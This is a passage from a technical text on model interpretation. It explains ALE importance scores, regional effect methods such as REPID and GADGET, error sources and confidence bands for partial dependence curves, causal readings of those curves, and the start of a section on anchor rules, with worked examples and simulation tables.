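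The variance of the curve misses interactions. It is zero for the product of two independent features, although both affect the prediction. Zhu and Apley therefore add a score for the total effect. They keep the changes within each interval separate instead of averaging them, then join one change from each interval end to end to form a set of curves. The score is the variance across these curves. If the model is additive in the feature, the curves coincide and the total effect equals the main effect. If the curves spread out, the total effect is larger, and the difference between the two effects indicates how strongly the feature interacts with others.

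The result depends on which changes the analyst joins. Zhu and Apley's simplest rule sorts the changes within each interval by size, then joins the smallest changes from all the intervals into one curve, the second smallest into another, and so on. With a jagged model such as a random forest, this puts random errors of the same sign in the same curve, which makes the score too high. Their other rule joins changes from cases that are similar in the remaining features, so the errors tend to cancel. It finds such cases by repeatedly splitting all the intervals at once on whichever feature best separates large changes from small ones.

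To test the scores, they repeated Apley's neural-network simulation, with the formula X₁ + X₂² plus noise, on 100 new artificial data sets. The table gives the square root of each score, to match the units of the prediction, with the standard deviation over the 100 runs in brackets. The correct values for the ALE and Shapley scores, calculated from the formula, are about 0.293 for X₁ and 0.304 for X₂. Permutation scores are on a larger scale.

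| Score | X₁ | X₂ | Average gap between the two | Run with the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, main effect | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.051 | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Permutation, marginal | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.139 | 0.201 and 0.930 |
| Shapley, marginal | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.127 | 0.689 and 0.005 |

On average, all three methods correctly rate the two features as about equally important. They differ in how far a single run can be trusted, which matters because an analyst normally has only one. In the worst run, the Shapley score gave nearly all the importance to X₁ and almost none to X₂. The total-effect scores, which the table omits, were within 0.002 of the main-effect scores, as they should be for a formula without interactions.

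This is good evidence that the ALE score is more stable when features are almost identical, but the test favors ALE. The correlation is extreme, and the correct values assume that importance should equal the variance of each additive term. Zhu and Apley list this among the properties they consider desirable, but admit that some of these are debatable. They report that with mild correlations, ALE scores rank features much as permutation and Shapley scores do, so ALE's main advantage in those cases is speed.

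The total-effect score can also miss an interaction that is not visible in the data. Among the six flats, the two in each interval have the same number of rooms, so their rent changes by the same amount. The joined curves therefore coincide, and the score indicates no interaction between area and rooms, although the formula contains one.

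## Subgroups in which the curves agree

The ICE plot of the six flats shows that rents rise with area at three different rates, but it doesn't show that the number of rooms explains the difference. An analyst who thinks to colour the curves by number of rooms can discover this. Regional effect methods automate the search by splitting the data on simple conditions, such as "one room", until the curves within each group nearly coincide. They then draw one average curve per group.

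An early method, VINE, first clustered curves with similar slopes, then looked for a condition to describe each cluster. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) object that the resulting conditions often overlap and that some clusters still mix curves of different shapes. Their method, REPID, considers only groups that a condition on a feature can separate.

### Splitting the six flats

REPID grows a decision tree, but it groups cases by the shape of their curves instead of by their outcomes:

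1. Compute each case's ICE curve and subtract the curve's own average over the grid, so that only its shape remains.
2. At each grid point, square the distance between each centred curve and the average centred curve of the group. The sum over all cases and grid points is the group's loss.
3. For every other feature and every possible threshold, split the group in two and add up the losses of the two halves.
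4. Keep the split with the lowest total, and repeat the search within each half.

Each flat's centred curve is its slope × (area − 3.5), and the average slope is 20. A one-room flat has a slope of 15, so its curve differs from the average curve by 5 × (area − 3.5). Over areas 1 to 6, the squares of (area − 3.5) add up to 17.5, so this flat's loss is 25 × 17.5 = 437.5. The other one-room flat and the two three-room flats have the same loss, and the two-room flats have none.

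| Groups | Slopes of the average curves | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| All six flats | 20 | 1,750 |
| One room / two or three rooms | 15 / 22.5 | 437.5 |
| One room / two rooms / three rooms | 15 / 20 / 25 | 0 |

The first split removes 75 per cent of the original loss and the second removes the rest. Each of the three final curves is exact for every flat in its group.

The result is a set of if-then regions. For example, if a flat has one room, its predicted rent rises by 150 euros for every ten square metres. The prediction still varies along a curve within each region, whereas an anchor is a rule under which the prediction stays the same.

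With real data the loss rarely reaches zero, so the analyst needs a stopping rule. She can limit the depth of the tree or set a minimum group size. She can also require each split to remove at least a fraction γ of the loss that the previous split removed. In the example, the second split removes a third as much loss as the first, so γ = 0.2 would allow it and γ = 0.5 would not.

The loss removed by a feature's splits also indicates how strongly that feature interacts with the one under study. To test this, Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio trained a random forest on 500 cases from the formula

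Y = 0.2X₁ − 8X₂ + 8X₂ × 1(X₁ > 0) + 16X₂ × 1(X₃ = 0) + noise,

in which the slope in X₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on X₁ and X₃. REPID split the curves for X₂ first on X₃, which removed 83.5 per cent of the loss, and then split both groups on X₁, which brought the total to 97.5 per cent. It ignored the three irrelevant features in the data.

For a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, splits on sex, passenger class, fare and port of embarkation removed only 64 per cent of the loss in the curves for age. In the resulting subgroups, the predicted chance of survival fell steeply between infancy and the twenties for male passengers in the middle and lower classes, but stayed high at every age for female passengers in the upper and middle classes.

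### One set of regions for several features

REPID produces separate regions for each feature. It would split the flats by rooms to explain the effect of area, and by area to explain the effect of rooms. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for one set of regions for several features. The analyst chooses which features' curves should agree and which features may appear in the conditions, and GADGET adds up the losses of the chosen curves.

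Suppose she chooses area and rooms for both roles. The curves for rooms have a loss of 875, so the total loss is 2,625. Separating the one-room flats reduces the total to 500, and splitting at 35 square metres reduces it to 267, so GADGET splits by area first. The area split reduces the loss more because GADGET counts only the grid points inside each region. After that split, the curves for area are half as long and have less room to diverge.

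If the loss of every feature reaches zero, the model is additive within each region, meaning that it equals a constant plus one curve per feature there.

GADGET also works with ALE plots and with SHAP dependence plots, which show each case's SHAP value for a feature against the value of that feature. The condition is that the local effect, meaning the quantity the method computes for a single case, contains only terms that involve the feature under study. Herbinger and colleagues call this local decomposability. Take a model of the form

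f = g(x) + h(z) + q(x, z),

where q is the interaction. The local effect may contain parts that come from g and q, but none from h. At a given x, the part from g is the same for all cases, so it disappears when GADGET subtracts the group average. The loss then measures only the interaction.

A raw ICE curve doesn't satisfy the condition because it includes h(z), but centred ICE curves and the slopes used to compute an ALE plot do. SHAP values also satisfy it, but they divide each interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature's value includes half of a two-way interaction.

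This division makes complex interactions harder to detect. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which the slope of X₁ depended on four other features and took a different value in each of five regions. They trained boosted trees and applied GADGET in 30 runs. With PD curves, GADGET found a median of five regions, the correct number. With SHAP values calculated on the whole data set, the median was two, and GADGET continued past the first split in only 10 per cent of the runs. Recalculating the SHAP values within each new group restored the median of five but required considerable computation. With ALE, GADGET found the correct conditions but tended to continue splitting, with a median of seven regions and a maximum of 15.

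### Filtering out accidental splits

Some curves diverge only because the model has learned noise, and GADGET may then split on a feature that does not really interact. Herbinger and colleagues propose a screening step called PINT, which shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model and computes each feature's loss, 100 or 200 times over. A feature passes if its loss in the original model exceeds 95 per cent of its losses from the shuffled data. PINT's shuffling removes every effect, whereas Friedman and Popescu's reference runs for the H-statistic preserve the additive effects.

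In a test with 300 or 500 cases, X₁ interacted with X₂, and X₃ was a near-copy of X₂. Without PINT, GADGET also split on X₃, and sometimes on an irrelevant fourth feature. PINT excluded X₃ and the fourth feature, and nearly always kept X₁ and X₂. But PINT is not a formal guarantee, and Herbinger and colleagues show that its false-alarm rate can exceed 5 per cent when features are strongly dependent and a false interaction is easier to learn than the true one.

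They also applied both steps to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. PINT kept only the hour and whether it was a working day. GADGET then split the ALE curves once, by working day, and removed 88 per cent of the loss. Predicted rentals peak at rush hour and dip around noon on working days, while the pattern is reversed on other days. When the researchers added temperature back, GADGET also split the working days by temperature, which reduced the remaining disagreement between the hourly effects. PINT had rejected temperature because its own effect varied little, but such a feature can still be useful for defining subgroups.

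In another application of GADGET, Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They used its high and low ratings for 3,373 defendants. GADGET split the defendants by age and then by number of prior crimes, which produced four regions and reduced the loss by 86 per cent. The model's predictions differed most by ethnicity and gender for defendants over 32 with many prior crimes and for younger ones with few, while the PD curves for all defendants showed only slight average differences. This finding is about the imitation and may not hold for COMPAS itself.

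### Boundaries that depend on extrapolation

REPID and the PD version of GADGET compare whole ICE curves, including the parts where the model extrapolates. The REPID paper proves that correlation between the feature under study and the others does not influence the splits, because the loss contains no covariance between them. This is true for a fixed function f, but correlation affects what a flexible model learns about regions without data. The paper's test with a correlation of 0.9 used a linear model with the correct terms, which extrapolates well.

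The later GADGET experiments show the difference. The outcome was 3X₁ when X₃ was positive and −3X₁ otherwise, plus X₃ and noise, so the correct first split was on X₃. With correlations of up to 0.7 between X₁ and X₃, every version of GADGET found this split in all 30 runs. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, the ALE version still found it in every run, the SHAP version in 97 per cent and the PD version in only 70 per cent. With an additive model that included the correct interaction, the PD version found it in 97 per cent.

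The two trees that make identical predictions for all six real flats show how this happens. The table shows how much each ICE curve rises from small to large areas, and then REPID's loss before and after each possible first split.

| Model | Rise for 1, 2 and 3 rooms (euros) | Loss before splitting | One-room flats separate | Three-room flats separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent formula | 750, 1,000, 1,250 | 1,750 | 437.5 | 437.5 |
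| Area-first tree | 575, 200, 775 | 5,112.5 | 4,959 | 2,109 |
| Rooms-first tree | 0, 200, 0 | 800 | 600 | 600 |

For the area-first tree, REPID separates the three-room flats, and separating the one-room flats would achieve almost nothing. For the rooms-first tree, the two splits are equally good. This difference can only come from predictions for imaginary flats.

The ALE version avoids the problem here but finds no groups. Its loss is zero for both trees and for the rent formula when the area intervals end at 20, 40 and 60 square metres, so it misses the interaction, as Zhu and Apley's total-effect score does.

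### Showing the spread around an ALE curve

An analyst may want to see whether local effects differ before she looks for groups. An ordinary ALE plot hides this because it shows only averages. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, add the missing information. Their method computes the model's exact slope at each case, then the mean and standard deviation of the slopes within each interval. It draws the ALE curve inside a shaded band whose half-width at x is

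√(Σ width² × variance of the slopes),

where the sum covers the intervals up to x. A second plot below shows the distribution of slopes in each interval.

They demonstrate it on Goldstein and colleagues' formula, in which the slope in X₂ is −5 or 5 depending on the sign of X₃. The average curve for X₂ is flat, but the band is wide and the slopes form two clusters. The plot does not show that X₃ is the cause, but GADGET would help identify it.

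For X₃, the band has no width, and Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that X₃ is unrelated to the output. This is misleading, because the expected outcome jumps when X₃ crosses zero. RHALE misses the jump because the slope is zero on both sides of it. Herbinger and colleagues found a large spread for X₃ around zero when they measured differences between interval edges in a neural network trained on a similar formula. RHALE can therefore miss sharp thresholds even in models that are not trees.

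RHALE also chooses the interval widths. If an interval is too wide, the variance within it includes changes in the average slope from left to right:

measured variance = true spread + variation of the average slope within the interval.

With all six flats in one interval, the slopes of 15, 20 and 25 have a standard deviation of about 4.5, although flats of similar size mostly have the same slope. Very narrow intervals avoid this distortion but contain too few cases for a reliable estimate. RHALE therefore looks for the intervals that minimize

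Σ (1 − α × share of cases in the interval) × measured variance × width.

The first factor favours intervals that contain many cases when several solutions are similarly good. α is typically 0.2, and each interval must usually contain at least 5% of the cases. The algorithm restricts the edges to a fine grid and finds the best combination by dynamic programming, which builds the solution from the best solutions for shorter ranges. It needs each slope only once, so choosing among up to about 100 intervals takes a couple of seconds, however slow the model is.

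Gkolemis and colleagues tested this with a function whose slope in X₁ changed at 0.2, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. Over 30 samples of 500 cases, RHALE estimated the average slopes and their spread more accurately than any number of equal-width intervals did. It used narrow intervals for the two short pieces between 0.4 and 0.5 and wide ones for most of the rest. For a smoothly curved function, its accuracy came close to that of the best fixed width.

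They then took samples of 1,000 cases from a housing data set with 15,639 training cases and compared the results with estimates from the full set. For latitude and median income, RHALE again came close to the best equal-width intervals, without the analyst having to know them in advance. However, Apley's estimator uses quantile intervals. The difference hardly matters in the simulations, where X₁ is evenly spread, but the housing test does not show that RHALE improves on quantile intervals.

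### Small groups and unstable splits

Splitting works best when the effect changes abruptly with another feature, as it does between working days and weekends. If the effect changes gradually, the tree needs many groups to approximate it. For the flats, an extra room adds 5 × area to the rent, so the six curves for rooms have six different slopes. A split at 35 square metres reduces their loss from 875 to 200, but the loss only reaches zero when each flat has its own group. Herbinger and colleagues recommend a tree depth of 3 to 6 and a γ between 0.1 and 0.25. A depth of 6 allows up to 64 regions, each with its own set of curves.

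Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* that the sampling variance of a centred PD curve is the variance of the centred ICE curves divided by the number of cases. Splitting the data into subgroups reduces both the variance of the ICE curves and the number of cases, so a small group can still have a precise PD curve if its ICE curves nearly coincide. ALE is more sensitive to sample size, because each interval contains only some of the group's cases.

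The boundaries can also be unstable. Separating the three-room flats from the rest reduces the loss for area to 437.5, exactly as separating the one-room flats does. One more one-room flat would break the tie one way, and one more three-room flat would break it the other way. Both choices lead to the same groups after the second split, but an analyst who stopped after the first would report different regions depending on the choice. The REPID paper acknowledges that trees are known for this instability, though its measures of interaction strength remained stable over repeated simulations. Repeating the search on resampled data is therefore worthwhile before interpreting a particular threshold.

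## Estimation error and causal readings of the curves

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This is an accurate description of the model's predictions and of the data, in which patients with asthma had died less often. It would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, because hospital policy sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the better treatment lowered their death rate.

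People use PD and ALE curves to make three kinds of claim. A claim about one model's average prediction over a given set of cases involves no uncertainty, because the curve is simple arithmetic on the model's predictions. A claim about the relation that produced the data requires that the model has learned this relation and that there are enough cases to estimate the curve. A claim about what would happen if someone changed the feature requires knowledge of causes as well, which querying the model cannot provide.

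### Where the error comes from

Measuring the estimation error of a curve requires a true curve to compare it with. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define one by applying the PD formula to the true relation instead of the model. If r(x, z) is the average outcome among cases with features x and z, the true PD curve is E[r(x, Z)]. The true ALE curve is defined by applying the ALE formula to r. When features are strongly correlated, the true PD curve may not exist. For example, the formula may need the average rent of three-room flats of 10 square metres in a city that has no such flats, and therefore no average rent for them.

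Where the true curve does exist, Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error of an estimated curve at a given value of x into four parts:

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

To see what the parts mean, imagine repeating the whole analysis many times, with new training data and new cases for the averaging.

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the models the algorithm could have produced. For PD, it is the average error of those models over the marginal distribution of Z, so errors at unrealistic inputs count as much as any others. For ALE, it is the running sum of the average errors in the small prediction changes calculated near the data. Model variance measures how much the curve changes when the model is retrained on new data.

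The other two parts concern the cases used to compute the curve. Estimation variance measures how much the curve of one fixed model changes when it is computed on different cases. Estimation bias is a systematic gap between the estimated curve and that model's exact curve. For PD, this bias is zero on cases not used to train the model, but it may not be zero on the training data, because the model was fitted to those cases. ALE has estimation bias from two further sources, because its intervals have a finite width and an interval without cases gives no estimate of the change.

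Estimation variance depends on the number of cases in each average. A PD value averages n predictions. If these are independent and have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. ALE divides the same cases among K intervals, so each average uses only about n/K of them, and its variance is

σₖ² / (n/K) = (K/n) × σₖ²,

where σₖ² is the variance of the changes among the cases in interval k. The running total adds up these variances from left to right, and the chance allocation of cases to intervals contributes some more. If the model contains no interaction with the feature, all the changes in an interval are equal and σₖ² is zero. The estimation variance of a centred PD curve is zero in that case too.

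A large K does more harm with jagged models than with smooth ones. For a smooth model, doubling the number of intervals roughly halves the change in prediction across each interval, so σₖ² falls to about a quarter. Each average then uses half as many cases, but there are twice as many averages to add, so the total variance stays about the same. A jump in a tree's predictions, however, stays the same size no matter how narrow the interval around it, and a narrower interval leaves fewer cases for estimating that size.

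### How large the errors were in simulations

Heiß and colleagues measured the errors on artificial data from three known formulas. In one, the outcome was

Y = X₁ + X₂²/2 + X₁X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9. The second was a standard test function with independent features, and the third came from the physics of interfering waves. Each data set also had two irrelevant features. The researchers used samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases and repeated every combination 30 times with new data.

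They trained generalized additive models (GAMs), which here add up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs of features. They also trained boosted trees with XGBoost, a widely used program. For each kind of model, they tuned one version for accuracy and deliberately overfit another, so that it learned much of the noise in its training data.

They also compared three ways of choosing the cases for the curve. An analyst can train the model on all the data and compute the curve on the same cases, or train it on 80 per cent and compute the curve on the remaining 20 per cent. The third option is five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the data, computes each model's curve on the remaining fifth and averages the five curves.

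The table shows the mean squared errors of the tuned models' curves for X₁ in the correlated setting, with 1,250 cases. The researchers centred each curve and compared it with the true curve of the same type, PD or ALE.

| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, GAM | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| PD, XGBoost | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, GAM | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
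| ALE, XGBoost | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

The true PD curve for X₁ is the straight line x₁, because X₂ averages zero and the product term drops out. On training data, XGBoost's PD curve has a mean squared error of 0.28, so it is typically off by about 0.53. That is large for a line that runs only from −1 to 1 over the middle two thirds of the cases. The same model's ALE curve is typically off by about 0.13.

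Nearly all of XGBoost's PD error is bias. On held-out data the bias is about 0.54, and its square makes up 0.29 of the 0.30 total error. Eight times as much data reduced the total only to 0.18, while the ALE error fell from 0.047 to 0.005. The GAM can represent the formula almost exactly, and its PD error is tiny. XGBoost's PD error therefore most likely arises because the trees extrapolate badly to combinations such as a high X₁ with a low X₂.

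However, the low ALE error only means that the estimate is close to the true ALE curve, which is the parabola x₁ + 0.45(x₁² − 1), not the straight line.

Better predictions did not always give more accurate PD curves either. With 10,000 cases, the PD error for X₁ on held-out data was 0.18 for the tuned trees but 0.10 for the overfitted trees. For X₂, the tuned trees had the lower error, 0.12 compared with 0.27.

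When the features are independent, the two true curves have the same shape, so their errors are easier to compare. In the second setting, with 1,250 cases, the variance of the curve for X₁ was much higher for ALE if the trees overfitted:

| Total variance, XGBoost | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
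| PD, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

PD is therefore the steadier choice when features are independent, especially if the model is jagged. ALE's advantage with correlated features came from avoiding a bias that is small when features are uncorrelated.

Practitioners disagree about whether to compute these curves on training or held-out data. Some worry that training data will make an overfitted model look right, while others prefer the larger sample. In these simulations, using training data caused no noticeable extra bias in PD curves, even when the models overfitted. For ALE with 1,250 cases, bias was often lower on the training data. The held-out sample had only 250 cases for about 100 intervals, an average of two or three per interval, so about eight intervals would be empty by chance.

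Cross-validation also reduces model variance because it averages over five models. For the overfitted trees in the second setting, it lowered the model variance of the ALE curve for X₁ from 0.43 on training data to 0.08.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that estimating the curves on training data is safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative if the model may be overfitting. Their comparison slightly favours training data, because the model is then trained on 1,250 cases instead of 1,000. But an analyst with limited data faces the same trade-off, so the advice still seems sound. The evidence covers only two kinds of model and at most seven features. Some of the estimated parts of the error are also imprecise, and for ALE the estimation variance occasionally exceeded the total variance.

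To isolate the effect of sample size, the researchers computed curves from the true formulas, using samples of 10 to a million cases. For a feature with an interaction, the PD error fell in proportion to 1/n. The ALE error was closer to K/n in small samples and approached 1/n in large ones, as expected for a smooth function. For a feature without interactions, the PD error was negligible at every sample size, and the ALE error dropped sharply once there were as many cases as intervals.

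### Confidence bands and what they leave out

Molnar and colleagues describe a researcher who trains a random forest to predict heart disease from the records of 918 patients. The curve of predicted risk against age rises, with a small bump around 55. She cannot tell from a single curve whether the bump reflects the disease or chance.

The simplest confidence band treats the model as fixed. A PD value is an average, so the usual formula for the variance of an average applies:

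variance of PD(x) ≈ Σ [f(x, zᵢ) − PD(x)]² / (n(n − 1)).

The band extends above and below the curve by the square root of this variance times a factor from the t-distribution. The factor is about 2 in large samples and 2.57 for the six flats. At 60 square metres the six predictions are two each of 900, 1,200 and 1,500 euros, so the 95 per cent band around the average of 1,200 runs from about 918 to 1,482 euros. At 10 square metres it runs from about 153 to 247 euros.

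The rival model looks up the rent by area alone, so its band has no width. Its PD values are 150 euros at 10 square metres and 1,500 at 60. Both values lie outside the rent formula's band, although the two models make the same predictions for all six flats. A band from a single model shows how much that model's curve might change if the analyst averaged over other flats. It doesn't account for the possibility that other training data would have led to a different model.

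To include that uncertainty, Molnar and colleagues retrain the model several times:

1. Draw a random part of the data, such as 63.2 per cent, and train a model on it.
2. Compute the PD curve of this model on the remaining cases.
3. Repeat both steps about 15 times and average the curves.
4. At each value of x, compute the variance of the m individual curves and multiply it by 1/m + c.

If the curves were independent, the variance of their average would be the individual variance divided by m, and c would be zero. But the training sets overlap, so the curves are more alike than independent ones would be. The correction c is the number of cases left out of training divided by the number used for training, here 0.368/0.632 = 0.58. With 15 refits, it raises the multiplier on the individual variance from 0.07 to 0.65, which makes the band about three times as wide.

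In tests with linear models, single trees and random forests on two artificial formulas, the correction raised the share of nominal 95 per cent bands that contained the target curve from 33–59 per cent to 80–98 per cent. When the researchers drew fresh data for every refit, which is seldom possible in practice, the uncorrected formula gave the intended 95 per cent.

Coverage got worse as the researchers increased the number of refits from 2 to 30, because the bands kept shrinking although the data contained no new information. They recommend about 15 refits. Bootstrapping, which draws the training cases with replacement, usually gave wider and safer bands. However, if the analyst also tunes the model, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and validation data.

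Some models estimate their own uncertainty, and an analyst can convert that estimate into a band without refitting. These bands include uncertainty about the model but ignore the sampling error of the average. In a test with a linear formula, they covered the true PD curve about 35 per cent of the time for a linear model and 66 to 71 per cent for a Gaussian process, a flexible model that returns a probability distribution for each prediction. The bands from refitting covered it 95 to 97 per cent of the time.

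The R package ale, from *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, computes bootstrap bands for ALE curves in two ways. For a small data set, it can retrain the model on every bootstrap sample and take the band from the spread of the resulting curves. For a larger one, it can keep the model fixed and resample only the cases used to compute the curve. This is much faster, but the bands omit model variance, as the single-model PD band does.

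Even a perfect refitting band does not account for bias, because it surrounds the average curve of the models the algorithm tends to produce. In Heiß and colleagues' correlated setting, the tuned trees' PD curves for X₁ had a variance of only 0.012 on held-out data. A band of two standard deviations would extend about 0.2 on either side, but the curves were typically more than 0.5 away from the true curve, so the band would miss it over much of the range.

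### When partial dependence is a causal effect

A causal claim is about an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes E[Y | do(X = x)] for the average outcome if someone set X to x for every case. This can differ from E[Y | X = x], the average among cases that already have the value x. Zhao and Hastie give the example of students whose grades depend on how long they study. A model that predicts study time from grades may be accurate, and its PD curve will rise with grades. But giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long the student studied.

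Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's PD formula is identical to one that Pearl published in 1993 for calculating causal effects from observational data, the back-door adjustment formula. To derive it, divide the cases into groups with the same values z of the other features, and average over the groups:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(z | do(X = x)) × E[Y | do(X = x), Z = z].

If X does not influence Z, intervening on X does not change the group sizes, so P(z | do(X = x)) = P(z).

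Suppose also that Z accounts for every common cause of X and Y. Within a group, the cases that already have the value x are then comparable with the rest, and their average outcome is what the whole group would have if someone set X to x:

E[Y | do(X = x), Z = z] = E[Y | X = x, Z = z] = r(x, z).

Substituting both results gives

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(z) × r(x, z) = E[r(x, Z)],

which is the true PD curve. If the model f matches r, its own PD curve shows the causal effect. The group averages must also exist, so the data need cases with each value of x in every group. Otherwise the model fills the gaps by extrapolation.

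Pearl states the two causal conditions using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. X must not cause any feature in Z, directly or through other features. Z must also block every back-door path, a chain of arrows between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Such a path usually represents a common cause, like a location that affects both a flat's size and its rent.

Adding features to the model does not always help. In one of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams, X₄ influences both X₁ and the outcome, so the analyst has to adjust for it. But X₃ and X₅ both influence X₄, and X₃ also influences X₁, while X₅ also influences the outcome. If X₃ and X₅ both raise X₄, then among cases with the same X₄, a high X₃ tends to come with a low X₅, which creates a new link between X₁ and the outcome. The analyst therefore has to include X₃ or X₅ in the model as well as X₄.

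Zhao and Hastie apply the result to the Boston housing data to study how air pollution affects house prices. They assume that pollution doesn't influence any of the other features, such as crime, the age of homes and the distance to the city centre, and that these features block all back-door paths. They train three tree-based models on data from 506 areas. The PD curves suggest that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to a common cause missing from the data. The models can't settle this, because they would produce the same curves in either case.

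### When changing one feature changes another

Suppose a developer first chooses a flat's floor area and then divides it into one room for every 20 square metres, rounding up. The room counts of all six flats fit this rule. If she builds a flat of 60 square metres instead of 10, it will have three rooms instead of one, and the predicted rent will be 1,350 euros higher. The PD curve rises by only 1,000 euros because it keeps each flat's number of rooms fixed. The number of rooms is a mediator here, a feature through which area has part of its effect.

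Now suppose the developer decides the number of rooms first and then chooses an area to suit. Adding floor space to a finished plan no longer adds a room, so the PD curve gives the correct average rise in the predicted rent, 1,000 euros. The M curve's rise of 1,350 euros was correct under the first rule but is now too high, because it includes the effect of the extra rooms. The flats and the model are the same in both cases, so we can choose the right curve only if we know how developers plan. Under the first rule, ALE misses the effect of the extra rooms, as PD does, because it changes only the area of each flat.

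Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, present an example in which holding a mediator fixed reverses the direction of the effect. Parental income P raises the funding F of a child's school, and both affect the starting salary S of its graduates:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise.

If a model has learned the second formula exactly, its PD curve for parental income P falls by 2.25 as P goes from 0 to 1.5, because funding stays the same. But if richer parents lead to better-funded schools, the average salary changes by 2P³ − P², a rise of 4.5 over the same range. Someone who read the PD curve as the full causal effect would conclude that higher parental income reduces salaries.

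### Causal dependence plots

Loftus and colleagues propose to let the other features respond when the analyst changes one of them. To do this she needs a causal model of the features, which shows how each depends on the others. It does not have to include the outcome, because the prediction model supplies that part. For each case, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use the case's actual values to find its noise terms, meaning the parts of its features that the causal model does not explain.
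2. Change the feature under study, and recompute the features that depend on it with the same noise terms.
3. Enter all the new values into the prediction model.

Take a graduate with a parental income of 1.2 and school funding of 3.5. The causal model gives funding of 2 × 1.2³ = 3.456, so the noise term is 0.044. If the analyst lowers the income to 1, funding becomes 2 × 1³ + 0.044 = 2.044. A prediction model that has learned the salary formula exactly then gives these results:

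| What changes | Income entered | Funding entered | Predicted salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.06 |
| Income only, as in an ICE curve | 1 | 3.5 | 2.50 |
| Income, with its effect on funding | 1 | 2.044 | 1.04 |
| Only the effect on funding | 1.2 | 2.044 | 0.60 |

The analyst repeats this for a grid of incomes and draws one curve per graduate, plus their average. A total dependence plot uses the calculation in the third row, and a natural indirect dependence plot uses the one in the last row. A natural direct dependence plot changes income alone, and Loftus and colleagues prove that its curves are identical to the ICE and PD curves. PD therefore has a causal meaning for the model's predictions even when there is a mediator, but it shows only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through other features.

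With a total dependence plot, the model also has to extrapolate less if the features are correlated because one causes the other, since they then move together in the altered inputs. With the rule of one room per 20 square metres, for example, the calculation would never produce a one-room flat of 60 square metres.

The plots still show what the prediction model does, including its mistakes. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from the salary example, the curve for the forest's direct dependence on parental income rose, although the direct effect in the formula falls. Income and funding are closely related in these data, so the forest probably had too few cases to separate their effects. A correct causal model of the features cannot fix this kind of error.

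The causal model may also be wrong. Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curves for several plausible models and showing the range between them. In the salary example, they combine the original model with one in which parental income has no effect on funding. An algorithm can also infer causal models from the data, but it may not narrow them down to one. When they applied such an algorithm to records of breast tumours, it found a link between the size and the shape of cells but could not determine which influenced the other, so they compared the plots for the causal diagrams consistent with the data.

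## Anchors: searching for a rule that fixes the prediction

An anchor is a rule that keeps a prediction almost fixed, whatever values the features outside the rule take, whereas curves show how a prediction changes. In Ribeiro and colleagues' film-review example, the pair "not" and "bad" is an anchor because at least 95 per cent of the altered reviews that contain both words get a favourable prediction from the network. The word "not" alone is not enough, because a review with "not good" gets an unfavourable prediction. If either word is missing, the rule does not apply.

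### Precision and coverage

A predicate is one condition on the input, such as "the review contains the word bad" or "area above 20 square metres", and a rule is a set of predicates that must all hold. To test a rule, the analyst needs a perturbation distribution, D, which is a procedure for generating altered versions of the explained case. Write c for the case and c′ for an altered version, and let f return the predicted category instead of a score. Then

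precision(A) = P[f(c′) = f(c), given that rule A holds for c′],

coverage(A) = P[rule A holds for c′].

Among the altered inputs that satisfy the rule, precision is the share that get the same prediction as the case. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule, and is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence band.

The analyst chooses the precision she requires, τ. She can't usually calculate a rule's precision exactly, because D can generate far too many inputs to test, so she estimates it from a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore call A an anchor if it holds for the case and

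P[precision(A) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the risk she accepts that the sample misleads her. Among all such rules, they look for the one with the largest coverage. Without this last requirement the task would be trivial. A rule that lists every feature value of the case has a precision of 1, because only exact copies of the case satisfy it, but it is useless for any other case.

The 2016 prototype by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin instead searched for the shortest rule that was precise enough. Short rules usually have high coverage, but a longer rule sometimes covers more.

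### Altered reviews and photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues alter a review by keeping the words in the rule and replacing others with random words of the same part of speech. The new sentence has the same length, and it usually makes sense because words with similar meanings are the most likely replacements.

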